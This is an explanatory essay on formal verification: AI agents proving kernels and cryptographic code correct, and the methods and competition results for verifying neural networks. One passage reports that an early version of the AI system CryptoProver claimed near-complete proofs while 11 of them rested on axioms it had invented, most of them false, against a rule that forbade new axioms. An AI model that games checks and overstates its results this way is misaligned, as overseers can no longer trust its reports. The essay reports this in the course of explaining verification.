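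*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a close modern counterpart, in which two MIT researchers verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, with AI agents writing the proofs.

| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code covered | 7,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof development | 200,000 lines, written by hand | 1.6 million lines, of which agents wrote 1.27 million and tools generated the rest |
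| Effort | About 25 person-years, including design and coding | 102 days for two researchers and their agents |
| Left out | 1,200 lines of assembly and boot code | Guarantees of progress, and of no information leaks between processes |

Human effort on the xv6 proof was less than a tenth of even the seL4 team's estimate for a repeat. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers. The comparison is not quite fair to either project. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could use proof tools that did not exist in 2009, and they did not have to write a kernel. But their proof covers several processor cores running at once, and it applies to the compiled program, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Unlike the xv6 proof, the seL4 proof showed that every kernel call eventually finishes.

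Changing verified code used to take a lot of work too. One redesign of a seL4 feature changed less than 5% of the code and took about a person-year to re-verify. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved their proof to a new version of xv6 26 times, and the typical update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. Most of those updates only shifted addresses in the compiled program. An update that added a check to the source code and moved most of the addresses took 12 hours.

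The researchers still did a good deal of the thinking. They typed 6,058 prompts, half of them 13 words or shorter, but the long ones told the agents which abstraction to use or rejected one that an agent had proposed. The computer scientist Ilya Sergey had a similar experience verifying the borrow checker for Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker rejects programs that misuse references, as Rust's compiler does, and a proof about the checker applies to every program it accepts. Claude repaired proofs and filled in routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed a person. According to a presentation by the organisation behind Lean, the work produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. That is a speedup of about four times, much smaller than in the comparison between the kernels, and it rests on a guess about how long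 the work would otherwise have taken.

Other projects have moved at a similar pace. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) reports that agents wrote 236,372 lines of Lean about programs on the Ethereum blockchain in fifteen days. The author, who supervised them, estimated spending 60 to 75 hours on the work. That speed depended on machinery built over the preceding months. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks.

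### The two verifications of Signal

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that verified curve25519-dalek, a library that the messaging app Signal uses for elliptic-curve arithmetic. The run took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99. Inc. Russia reported that the system had verified Signal's protocol, which governs how two phones agree on keys and exchange messages, but CryptoProver verified only the library. The report, which takes its figures from the paper, also says that the same task once took three people five months. A direct comparison overstates CryptoProver's advantage, because the system started with the contracts of the library's public functions and a collection of trusted mathematical facts already in place. It still had to work out all the intermediate contracts and proofs, which is a large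 part of the job.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind used AI agents to produce a machine-checked proof about Signal's encryption protocol. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the protocol's mathematics and another 5.3 million on whether the compiled program implements it. The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). To test the system, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and it proved both versions insecure. The proof covers only parts of the protocol, and The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* quotes researcher Swarat Chaudhuri as saying there is "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all software.

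### How often models succeed without help

Experts chose and steered these projects, so benchmarks give a better idea of what models can do alone. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked nine models to write programs together with proofs that the programs met them. In September 2025, 82% of the Dafny tasks they attempted were solved by at least one model, as were 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the main set of Lean tasks. The best single model solved 68% in Dafny, 31% in Verus and 18% in Lean. Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code.

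Success rates have since risen on easier tasks. DafnyBench tests whether a model can restore the invariants and other hints removed from 782 finished programs. The best result was 68% in mid-2024, and Bursuc and colleagues got 89% from one model a year later. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.7% with a system that feeds the verifier's error messages back to the model and lets it try again. The same approach solved 56% of 250 programming competition problems, where the model also had to write the program, but only 28% of the hard ones. A single attempt by GPT-5.5 solved 12%, so much of the success comes from the verifier's feedback. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the rates are probably higher now.

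Breen and colleagues then ran the verified programs against the competitions' original tests. Only 38 of the 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems passed. The other 89 gave no wrong answers but were too slow or used too much memory, because the specifications set no limit on either.

Larger programs, whose parts depend on one another, are harder to verify. *KVerus* (2026) reports a 51% success rate on tasks from whole Rust projects, where a proof may need facts from several files. DafnyComp, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues released in 2025, uses programs made of several interacting functions. Models that could handle single functions did much worse when they had to write contracts that fitted together. In five cases, an early version of CryptoProver completed the proof it was working on but broke proofs in neighbouring modules. It missed the breakages because it checked only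 the verifier's output for its own target. Sun and colleagues fixed this by making the system re-check every file it had edited.

These are failures to find a proof, and a verifier that checks the whole program catches them all. The problem is harder when every part has a valid proof but the whole program still does something nobody wanted.

### Do verified parts make a verified whole?

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura argues that proofs solve a problem that testing cannot. Two components may pass all their tests and still fail together because they rely on different assumptions about each other. If each has a proof against a shared specification, he writes, "the composition is guaranteed correct by construction". He also expects the advantage of proofs over testing to grow faster than the size of the system.

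A commenter in a thread about this essay on the programming forum Lobsters called the claim a plain mistake, because two components can each satisfy their own specification and still interact in a way that breaks a property of the whole system. The commenter said this is one of the most common ways for verified code to fail, and pointed to examples collected by the computer scientist Pamela Zave.

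Both sides are right about different properties. For ordinary contracts in a sequential program, composition works as de Moura describes. If a sorting function guarantees a sorted list and binary search requires one, running them in that order is safe, and nobody has to read the code of either.

Secrecy is different, because components that each provably reveal nothing about a secret can reveal it together. Suppose a program holds a secret digit s and a random digit r. One component publishes the last digit of s + r, which by itself reveals nothing about s, since all ten results are equally likely whatever s is. Another publishes r, which is independent of s. Anyone who sees both outputs can work out s. If the published digits are 2 and 5, s must be 7, because 7 + 5 = 12.

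Another example is deadlock. One function locks a file and then a printer, and another locks the printer and then the file. Each returns the right result whenever it finishes. If they run at the same time, each can take its first lock and then wait forever for the other's.

Someone else in the thread suggested that de Moura's "shared specification" might mean one specification for the whole system. If so, his claim still holds, but it is weaker. Somebody has to state the property of the whole system and prove that the contracts of its parts imply it. No such proof exists for the two components that leak the digit, so they would fail at this step.

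Kaashoek and Zeldovich's figures give an idea of the extra work. The proofs of the individual functions in xv6 take up 445,970 lines, and only 3,288 more connect each proof to those of the functions it calls, which supports de Moura's view. But another 145,938 lines define the kernel's data structures and the rules that all the functions share, such as what each lock protects. Connecting the proofs takes so few lines because these rules came first, and the researchers were heavily involved in designing them. Even so, the final theorem doesn't cover progress or leaks between processes, the two kinds of property in the examples above.

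Contracts still help prove properties of the whole system, because the proof can use the contracts and ignore the code behind them. This saves real work when the code runs to millions of lines. De Moura claims that the advantage keeps growing with size, but he offers no measurements. Whether it does probably depends on how many of the properties people care about are properties of the whole system, and for an AI system, that could be most of them.

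### What someone still has to read

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with its 17 million unread lines of Lean, shows how little reading a proof can require. Hindustan Times reports that the day after the proof's release, the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and announced "full confidence" in the result. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers closely tied to the primes. It can be stated in one sentence: wherever the function is zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is 1/2.

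A reader has to check that the Lean theorem states the intended claim, and that "zeta function" and its other terms have their usual definitions. If the file defined the zeta function as something that is never zero, the theorem would be trivially true, and the kernel would still accept it. The reader also has to check the axioms, which are the statements a proof assumes without proving them. This check is short because provers can list the axioms automatically.

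The early version of CryptoProver, an AI system, reported that it had finished 97.1% of its proofs. When Sun and colleagues audited the result, they found 11 "proofs" that rested on axioms the system had made up, and 10 of these axioms were false. The instructions had forbidden new axioms, but nothing enforced the ban. The system never broke the rule against changing the specification, which a program did enforce. The later version automatically rejects any work that adds an axiom.

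The amount of reading that a proof saves depends on how much shorter the statement is than the thing it describes. The saving is enormous for the Riemann hypothesis, but there is none for a function that returns the larger of two numbers, because its specification has three clauses and its code has two lines. The xv6 kernel is in between. Kaashoek and Zeldovich prove that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. Using a command in their prover, they found that this theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions. That is more than two-thirds of the length of the kernel, not counting 21,212 lines from an existing model of the processor. However, only 1,591 of the 4,627 lines describe what the programs may print. Most of the rest describe memory and devices, and would work equally well for a kernel ten times the size.

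Long statements can also contain mistakes that a proof cannot reveal. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from their originals. A commenter in the Lobsters thread described AI-assisted specifications that define "valid" as "P or Q" and then prove that something with neither P nor Q is not valid. The proof is correct, but it only repeats the definition. According to the commenter, only people who already know how to write such specifications avoid this mistake.

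As proofs become easier to produce, specifications take up a larger share of the work. The DeepMind team spent most of its effort on them, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents also marked about 1% of the code and proofs for a person to look at. De Moura suggests that in some cases the specification can be a slow program that is obviously correct, with a proof that a fast program always gives the same answers. But someone still has to read the slow program to see that it is correct. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run a verification company, warn in Inc. Russia's report that specifications written by AI can give developers a false sense of security.

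Writing down what a program does can also expose a fault that no proof would have caught. In xv6, the `kill` command stops the process with a given number. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich specified it, they found that `kill(0)` marked an unused slot in the kernel's table of processes, so a later, unrelated process would die as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's safety rules, and the agents could have proved that the code matched a specification describing this behaviour exactly. The researchers decided that nobody would want `kill` to work this way, and changed the code.

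## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

The best verifiers can prove properties of some neural networks with millions of weights, but each proof usually covers only slight variations of a single input. The properties are also far simpler than those people have proved about operating system kernels and cryptographic code, and most only require one number to stay above or below another.

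### The network verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network, an input region and an output condition. The region usually sets a lower and an upper limit for each input. The verifier tries to prove that the condition holds throughout the region or to find a counterexample, an input in the region that violates the condition, but it may run out of time before doing either.

The most common property is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. For example, a proof might show that a photograph correctly labelled as a cat keeps that label when each colour value changes by at most one step on a scale from 0 to 255. For a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, the proof would cover up to 3^3072 images, or about 10^1466. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^7398 possible images of that size, and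 a proof for one photograph doesn't establish robustness for another.

### Three ways to bound one small network

Recall that relu(x) leaves a positive x alone and turns a negative x into zero. This network has two such units and computes the absolute value of x:

y = relu(x) + relu(−x)

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1.

Intervals are too crude for this. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives y at most 2. But y could reach 2 only if both units output 1 at the same time, and the first does so only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1. Intervals don't track this relationship between the units, just as they didn't track the one between low and high in the binary search.

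Splitting into cases proves the bound. If x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x. If x is below 0, the first unit outputs 0, so y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1.

A third method needs no cases. Between −1 and 1, the graph of relu(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, which joins its two end points. In the same way, relu(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

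y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels, so the bound holds across the whole region.

### Bound propagation, and branch and bound

Bound propagation applies the straight-line method to large networks. A well-known version is CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. It works roughly like this:

1. Find the range of values that each unit can receive. If they are all positive, the unit passes its input on unchanged. If they are all negative, it outputs 0. Otherwise the unit is undecided.
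2. Enclose each undecided unit between a line above its graph and a line below it.
3. Work backwards from the output, replacing each unit with one of its lines, until the bound depends only on the network's inputs.
4. Find the largest value that this bound can take in the region. This is easy, because the bound is a plain sum of multiples of the inputs.

The ranges in step 1 come from applying the same procedure to the earlier layers. Nearly all of the computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly.

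Lines alone are sometimes not enough. Consider another network with two units, again for x between −1 and 1:

w = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5)

Its output is 0 until x reaches 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose we want to prove that w never exceeds 0.6. The first unit lies below (x + 1)/2, as before. The network subtracts the second unit, so we need a line below it, and any line a(x − 0.5) with a slope a from 0 to 1 will do. The best choice, a = 0.25, gives only w ≤ 0.75, so these lines cannot prove the property even though it is true.

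Branch and bound splits the region at an undecided unit and bounds each part separately. For x up to 0, both units output 0, so w is 0. For x from 0 to 1, the first unit outputs x, and choosing a = 0.5 for the second unit gives w ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Since w stays below 0.6 in both parts, the proof is complete. If the bound on one part had been too loose, the verifier would have split that part again.

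The tool α,β-CROWN combines these ideas. The α stands for an automatic search for the best slopes, and the β for a way of including the splits in the bounds. The tool won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, in 2025 and 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools have converged on this combination of bound propagation with branch and bound.

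### Why the number of cases can explode

Each undecided unit can double the number of cases. Ten undecided units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to 2 × 10^90. In practice the tools examine far fewer, because many cases are impossible and a good bound can settle a large group of cases at once.

Theory suggests that no tool will always avoid the doubling. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that the verification problem is NP-complete for relu networks, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a basic obstacle for the field. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but every known algorithm for finding them takes exponentially long in the worst case.

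The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose a puzzle asks for true or false values of a, b, c and other variables that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit relu(c − a − b) outputs 1 when a and b are false and c is true, the only combination that breaks this clause, and 0 for the other seven combinations. A network with one such unit per clause can count the broken clauses, and extra units can rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The puzzle then has no solution exactly when the count is always at least 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether any puzzle of this kind has a solution.

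This concerns the worst case, and many real problems are easier. VNN-COMP includes 100 puzzles encoded this way, with up to 100 variables each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 13 tools solved all of them.

The number of inputs often matters more for verification than the number of weights. When a network has few inputs, a verifier can split the input region instead of the units. Cutting the ranges of five inputs into ten pieces each gives 100,000 small boxes, which a computer can check one by one. Cutting the ranges of 3,072 inputs in half gives 2^3072 boxes, too many to check.

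### Certificates that may be wrong with a small probability

Some methods avoid this growth by giving up certainty. In randomized smoothing, a program adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and that label comes up with probability p, which is above one half, a theorem guarantees that no change to the input shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, that distance is about 0.58. The method only needs to run the network, so it works on networks of almost any size. But the program estimates p from a sample, so there is a small chance, such as 0.1%, that the guarantee is wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the most common label among the noisy copies, not to the output of the original network.

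Another method, conformal prediction, runs the network on random inputs from the region and uses the results to predict a range for the outputs of further random inputs. The verifier NNV offers this for large networks. It suits random disturbances but not attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. In the 2025 competition, NNV reported that the property held in 190 of 200 problems about image classifiers, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 29 of the 200, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 problems. NNV probably used conformal prediction here, though Kaulen and colleagues do not say which method it used.

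### What the verifiers solved in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and takes away 150 for a wrong answer. The 2025 edition ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks, and the 2026 edition ranked 13 tools on 30. This table shows how many problems α,β-CROWN solved, by proof or by counterexample, in five of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
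|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

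The number of weights in the last row misleadingly makes it look like the most impressive result. The 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The benchmark's description gives neither the size of the changes nor the number of problems of each kind. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved 17 of them and found a counterexample to the other, and in 2026 it proved all 18.

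Each unit in the first layer of VGG16, a convolutional network, takes input from a three-by-three patch of pixels, so changing one pixel affects at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million units. The effect spreads through later layers, but a verifier still has far fewer undecided units to handle than if the whole image could change.

Other benchmarks also use very small regions. In one, a robot's camera may move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees. In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 99 of that benchmark's 100 problems, on networks with up to 7.4 million weights.

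The vision transformers are more relevant to modern AI, because language models are transformers too. The ones in this benchmark have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. They label about 60% of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove robustness in only about five out of eight problems, even though each colour value could change by at most 1/255. The benchmark's designers had removed the problems that a simple method could prove and those where an attack found a counterexample, so the rate on unselected images would be higher.

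In 2026, another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That would be a big advance, but it still needs confirmation. The benchmark is poor at exposing false proofs because its designers had removed the problems with known counterexamples, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. It also solved only 49 of the 200 problems about 100-class image classifiers.

Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen trained several image classifiers this way for a 2026 benchmark. One had to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 in every colour value. It labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stayed correct under every such change for 66.0% of test images. When the allowed change was 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary classifiers label well over 90% of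 the same images correctly.

Kaulen also trained a wider version of the first network. Its accuracy rose to 85.4%, but the proved share fell to 60.3%, and the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 seconds rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. This is a single comparison between two small networks, but the more accurate one was harder to prove things about, which is the opposite of what we would want for safety.

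Tools for verifying neural networks are improving quickly, partly with help from AI. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, is a verifier that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote over two months for a team at Stony Brook University. It gave no wrong answers and solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. People who argue that code is easier to verify than networks should therefore expect the tools for both to improve. A better verifier can greatly reduce the number of cases it has to check, but the NP-completeness result also applies to tools written by AI.

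### Wrong answers and rounding errors

A network verifier is a large program with bugs of its own. The table below shows how many answers the judges marked wrong in the main track, including invalid counterexamples. The 2025 organisers published two counts, one in which a counterexample had to break the condition exactly and one in which they allowed a rounding difference of one millionth.

| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
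|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| ACT | did not compete | did not compete | 10 |
| SuperSimple | did not compete | did not compete | 14 |
| Agate | did not compete | did not compete | 955 |

Vibecheck and two other newcomers, Bright and n2v, gave no wrong answers in 2026. Some of the high counts of wrong answers have simple explanations. SobolBox relies on sampling, and its developer acknowledges that its claims of proof are unsound. Agate's developer blames a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The best tool gave one wrong answer and 3,164 correct ones, a record about as good as that of the leading software verifiers.

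The gap between the two counts for 2025 comes from rounding. Computers store most fractions and large numbers only approximately, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors add up a network's terms in different orders. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples broke the condition on the machine where they were found but not on the judges' machine.

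Scores on SoundnessBench, a 2025 benchmark, depended on whether the judges allowed the tolerance. Each of its 50 problems had a hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof had to be wrong. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. CORA claimed 18 proofs and NeuralSAT claimed 12. Under the exact count, the judges gave points both for the counterexamples and for the proofs that contradicted them. Allowing the tolerance raised CORA's errors by 18 and NeuralSAT's by 12, matching the number of proofs each had claimed.

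The 2026 organisers replaced this with a stricter rule. They run every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. The input must lie exactly inside the region, and only an output that breaks the condition with no tolerance can refute another tool's proof. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against other tools. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because borderline cases still depend on how the computer carries out the arithmetic.

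The problem affects proofs as well as scores. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round their calculations. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but a proof from another tool may concern a slightly different function from the one the deployed network computes. A similar mismatch invalidated the proof of binary search. The effect is probably harmless when the proof leaves a comfortable margin, and matters most when an output barely meets its condition.

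In VNN-COMP, the neural network verification competition, a verifier can report that a property holds without supplying a checkable proof, so users have to trust the verifier. Researchers have begun to build network verifiers that output such proofs, and the organisers describe requiring them as a long-term goal.

### From local robustness to stable controllers

Some proofs cover more than the surroundings of one input. The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers that describe two aircraft, such as the distance between them, and output a recommended turn. One property states that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. This property covers a whole class of encounters and is clearly relevant to safety. Early attempts to verify such properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN took about two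 seconds on a typical one.

Some properties limit the output's range. For example, a database can use a small network to predict where a record is stored, and a verifier can prove that the prediction is never off by more than a set amount. Other properties concern monotonicity, which means that the output never falls, or never rises, as an input increases. A 2026 benchmark tested the collision-avoidance networks for monotonicity, and the leading tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties.

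A more ambitious goal is to prove stability, for example that a drone steered by a network will settle at a fixed point. Engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is lowest at the target and falls at every step from anywhere else. If a verifier proves this throughout a region, the drone must approach the target from any starting point in a suitable part of it. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 80 benchmark problems of this kind, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. But the benchmark lists only 275 weights and six inputs, and a second small network models the drone's physics, so the proofs apply to the real drone only as far as that network is accurate.

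Sasaki and colleagues describe a separate competition for verifying networks that control a machine over time. In one problem, a controller with five layers of 20 units drives a car, and the car in front suddenly slows down. The tools have to prove that the controlled car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The controller acts every tenth of a second, so the proof has to cover 50 decisions in a row. Each decision changes the network's next input, and any looseness in the bounds at one step carries over to later steps. Sasaki and colleagues say this kind of reasoning remains a key challenge, and that tools still cannot handle the very large networks in many real applications.

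### How close the proofs come to language models

One VNN-COMP benchmark is based on a European legal requirement that a chatbot disclose that it isn't human when someone asks. The benchmark's designers took sentences that ask this question, generated paraphrases of each, and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. The input region is the smallest box that contains all versions of one sentence. A small network with about 4,000 weights must recognise every point in the box as the same kind of question. A second network does the same for medical queries.

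α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these problems in 2026. It proved the property for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces, so the networks could be more reliable than this suggests. On the other hand, a proof covers only the small classifier. It does not show that the language model maps every new paraphrase into the box, or that the chatbot answers truthfully once the classifier has recognised the question.

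In September 2026, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tested a more direct method on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Before GPT-2 processes a text, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into 768 numbers. The method tries to certify that the model's choice of next token, out of 50,257, stays the same when these numbers change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, it certified 54% of 50 samples at first, but some of the certificates in the experiments were wrong. After the researchers increased a safety factor in the bounds from 1.5 to 2, the errors disappeared and the certified share fell to 40%.

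This isn't a proof in the same sense as the other results, because the safety factor appears to rest on a comparison with sampled inputs rather than on a theorem. A change of 0.002 is almost certainly too small to turn one word into another, so the certificate for a given text covers numerical disturbances but not even a single rewording.

A guarantee about how a language model behaves would have to cover much more. There are about 10^47 possible texts of ten GPT-2 tokens, and they do not form a small box around one example. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs of the network, and each run depends on the tokens that earlier runs produced, so the bounds would get looser with each run, as they do for the car controller, but in a vastly larger network. The guarantee would also need an output condition that a verifier can test, such as the inequality "the score for 'cat' stays highest", and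 nobody has written an inequality on a network's outputs that means "this answer is honest".

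## Why are networks harder to verify, if a network is also a program?

A trained network is a program that runs on an ordinary computer. An engineer could put its weights in one source file with the few lines of code that multiply and add them, and it would compile. Yet people have proved that whole kernels meet detailed specifications, while proofs about networks are few and narrow. Since both are programs, some other difference must explain this gap.

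### The same code runs any weights

The small network from the start computes the larger of two numbers as relu(a − b) + relu(b) − relu(−b). If we flip the sign of three of its nine weights, it computes the smaller one instead:

min(a, b) = relu(b) − relu(−b) − relu(b − a)

With a = 3 and b = 5, the terms are 5, 0 and 2, and the result is 5 − 0 − 2 = 3.

Both networks run the same inference code. A type checker accepts that code for any weights of the right shape, and a proof that the code never reads outside its arrays also covers both networks. These guarantees are useful, but they hold equally for a network that does its job and one that does the opposite.

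To get a stronger result, the tool has to treat the weights as part of the program. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, by Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), reports that ordinary software verifiers currently struggle with the scale and complexity of a network's complete low-level implementation.

### Decidable in theory, hopeless in practice

In theory, networks seem easier to verify than programs in general. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of what a program computes for every possible program. But a feed-forward network, one without loops, takes the same number of steps on every input, so it always finishes. If its inputs are numbers of limited precision, there are finitely many of them, so a tool can run the network on each one and check any property that can be tested on a single output.

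There are roughly 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, too many to check one by one. A computer that checked 10^18 images a second would need 10^7380 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Even if every atom in the observable universe were such a computer, the check would take about 10^7300 seconds.

So having a method for every network doesn't help in practice. Rice's theorem also does little to stop engineers from verifying code, because they only need a short argument about the program they have, like the two-case proof for the larger of two numbers.

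### What trained networks lack

Short arguments about code are possible largely because of how people write it. In binary search, a programmer can state what the variables `low` and `high` mean: if the item is in the list, its position is between them. The midpoint depends only on those two numbers, and the function as a whole has a contract.

A network has parts too, but training adjusts the weights only to improve the final output. It doesn't require any unit to do a job that someone could describe in a contract. The parts also depend heavily on one another. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, so two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units have a million connections between them. The values passed between layers have no stated meaning, so if a verifier proved that unit 417 never outputs more than 0.83, nobody would know whether that was good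 or bad.

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the standard language for giving properties to network verifiers has no way to refer to the units inside a network. If someone discovered what unit 417 was for, they could not state it in that language as an intermediate fact for the verifier to use.

Their paper also describes an "embedding gap" between the concepts in which people write specifications and the lists of numbers that a network receives and returns. Suppose a program converts a situation into numbers, runs a network on them, and converts the output into a decision. A proof about the whole program then takes three steps:

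1. Prove a property of the network, stated in terms of its numbers.
2. Show that this implies something about the real situations and decisions that the numbers stand for.
3. Show that the rest of the program behaves correctly if that is true.

Network verifiers handle only step 1, and the conversion can make that step harder. Suppose one input is a yes-or-no answer, coded as 1 or 0. Restricting the input to these two values splits the problem into two cases, and each additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of cases. The usual shortcut is to allow every value from 0 to 1. The verifier then has to prove the property for meaningless answers such as 0.97 too, and it may report a counterexample that can never occur.

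Specifications are much harder to write for networks that take photographs as input, because nobody has a formula for the pixel values that make up a realistic street scene. Researchers usually approximate the realistic inputs with a small region around each training example, which is partly why so many network proofs concern tiny changes to one image. Engineers could write a more useful specification for the collision-avoidance networks because the five inputs are already the concepts they care about.

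Part of this problem comes from the task and would remain if code replaced the network. A hand-written pedestrian detector would also take pixels as input, and its programmers would also have no formal definition of a pedestrian. The lack of contracts and meaningful intermediate values is more specific to trained networks. Researchers have tried to address it by working out what a network does and using that understanding in a proof.

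### Proving that a small transformer finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer and about 8,300 weights, and on average they answer 99.92% of inputs correctly. There are only 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so the researchers could also run the networks on all of them and compare.

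The goal was to prove a lower bound on accuracy, such as "this network is right on at least 95% of all inputs". Each proof combines a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on the weights never gives a figure higher than a network's true accuracy with a record of carrying out that calculation for a particular network. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

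To shorten the calculation, the researchers first worked out how the networks operate. A transformer's attention step gives each of the four numbers a share of attention and adds up their contributions, weighted by those shares. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. If the two largest inputs are 50 and 49, then 50 gets over three-quarters of the attention. The network then copies the number that gets the most attention.

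Even a little of this knowledge greatly reduces the number of inputs to check. For example, take the input 12, 50, 31, 7, and suppose the network answers 50 both when the 31 is replaced by a second 12 and when the 12 is replaced by a second 31. Because the output depends on a weighted average, the network must also answer 50 for the original input. It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

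A still shorter proof has to avoid going through all combinations of three numbers. It uses more of the explanation, for example that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its own size and hardly at all on the last number in the list. These are the averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
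| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid combinations of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages from variations | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Making it another sixteen times shorter loses 25 points.

The last two rows differ by one trick. To save work, the proof finds the worst case for two terms separately, even though both depend on the same number. The number can then take a different value in each term, much as the crude analyser discarded the relation between `low` and `high`. If one term barely depends on its other input, the proof can split that term into an average and a small variation, and keep the average with the first term. Someone has to know which term barely varies, and in this experiment that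 knowledge doubled the accuracy that the researchers could prove.

Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of the same kind across networks and found that the bound was usually tighter when the simplified description of attention fitted the network more closely.
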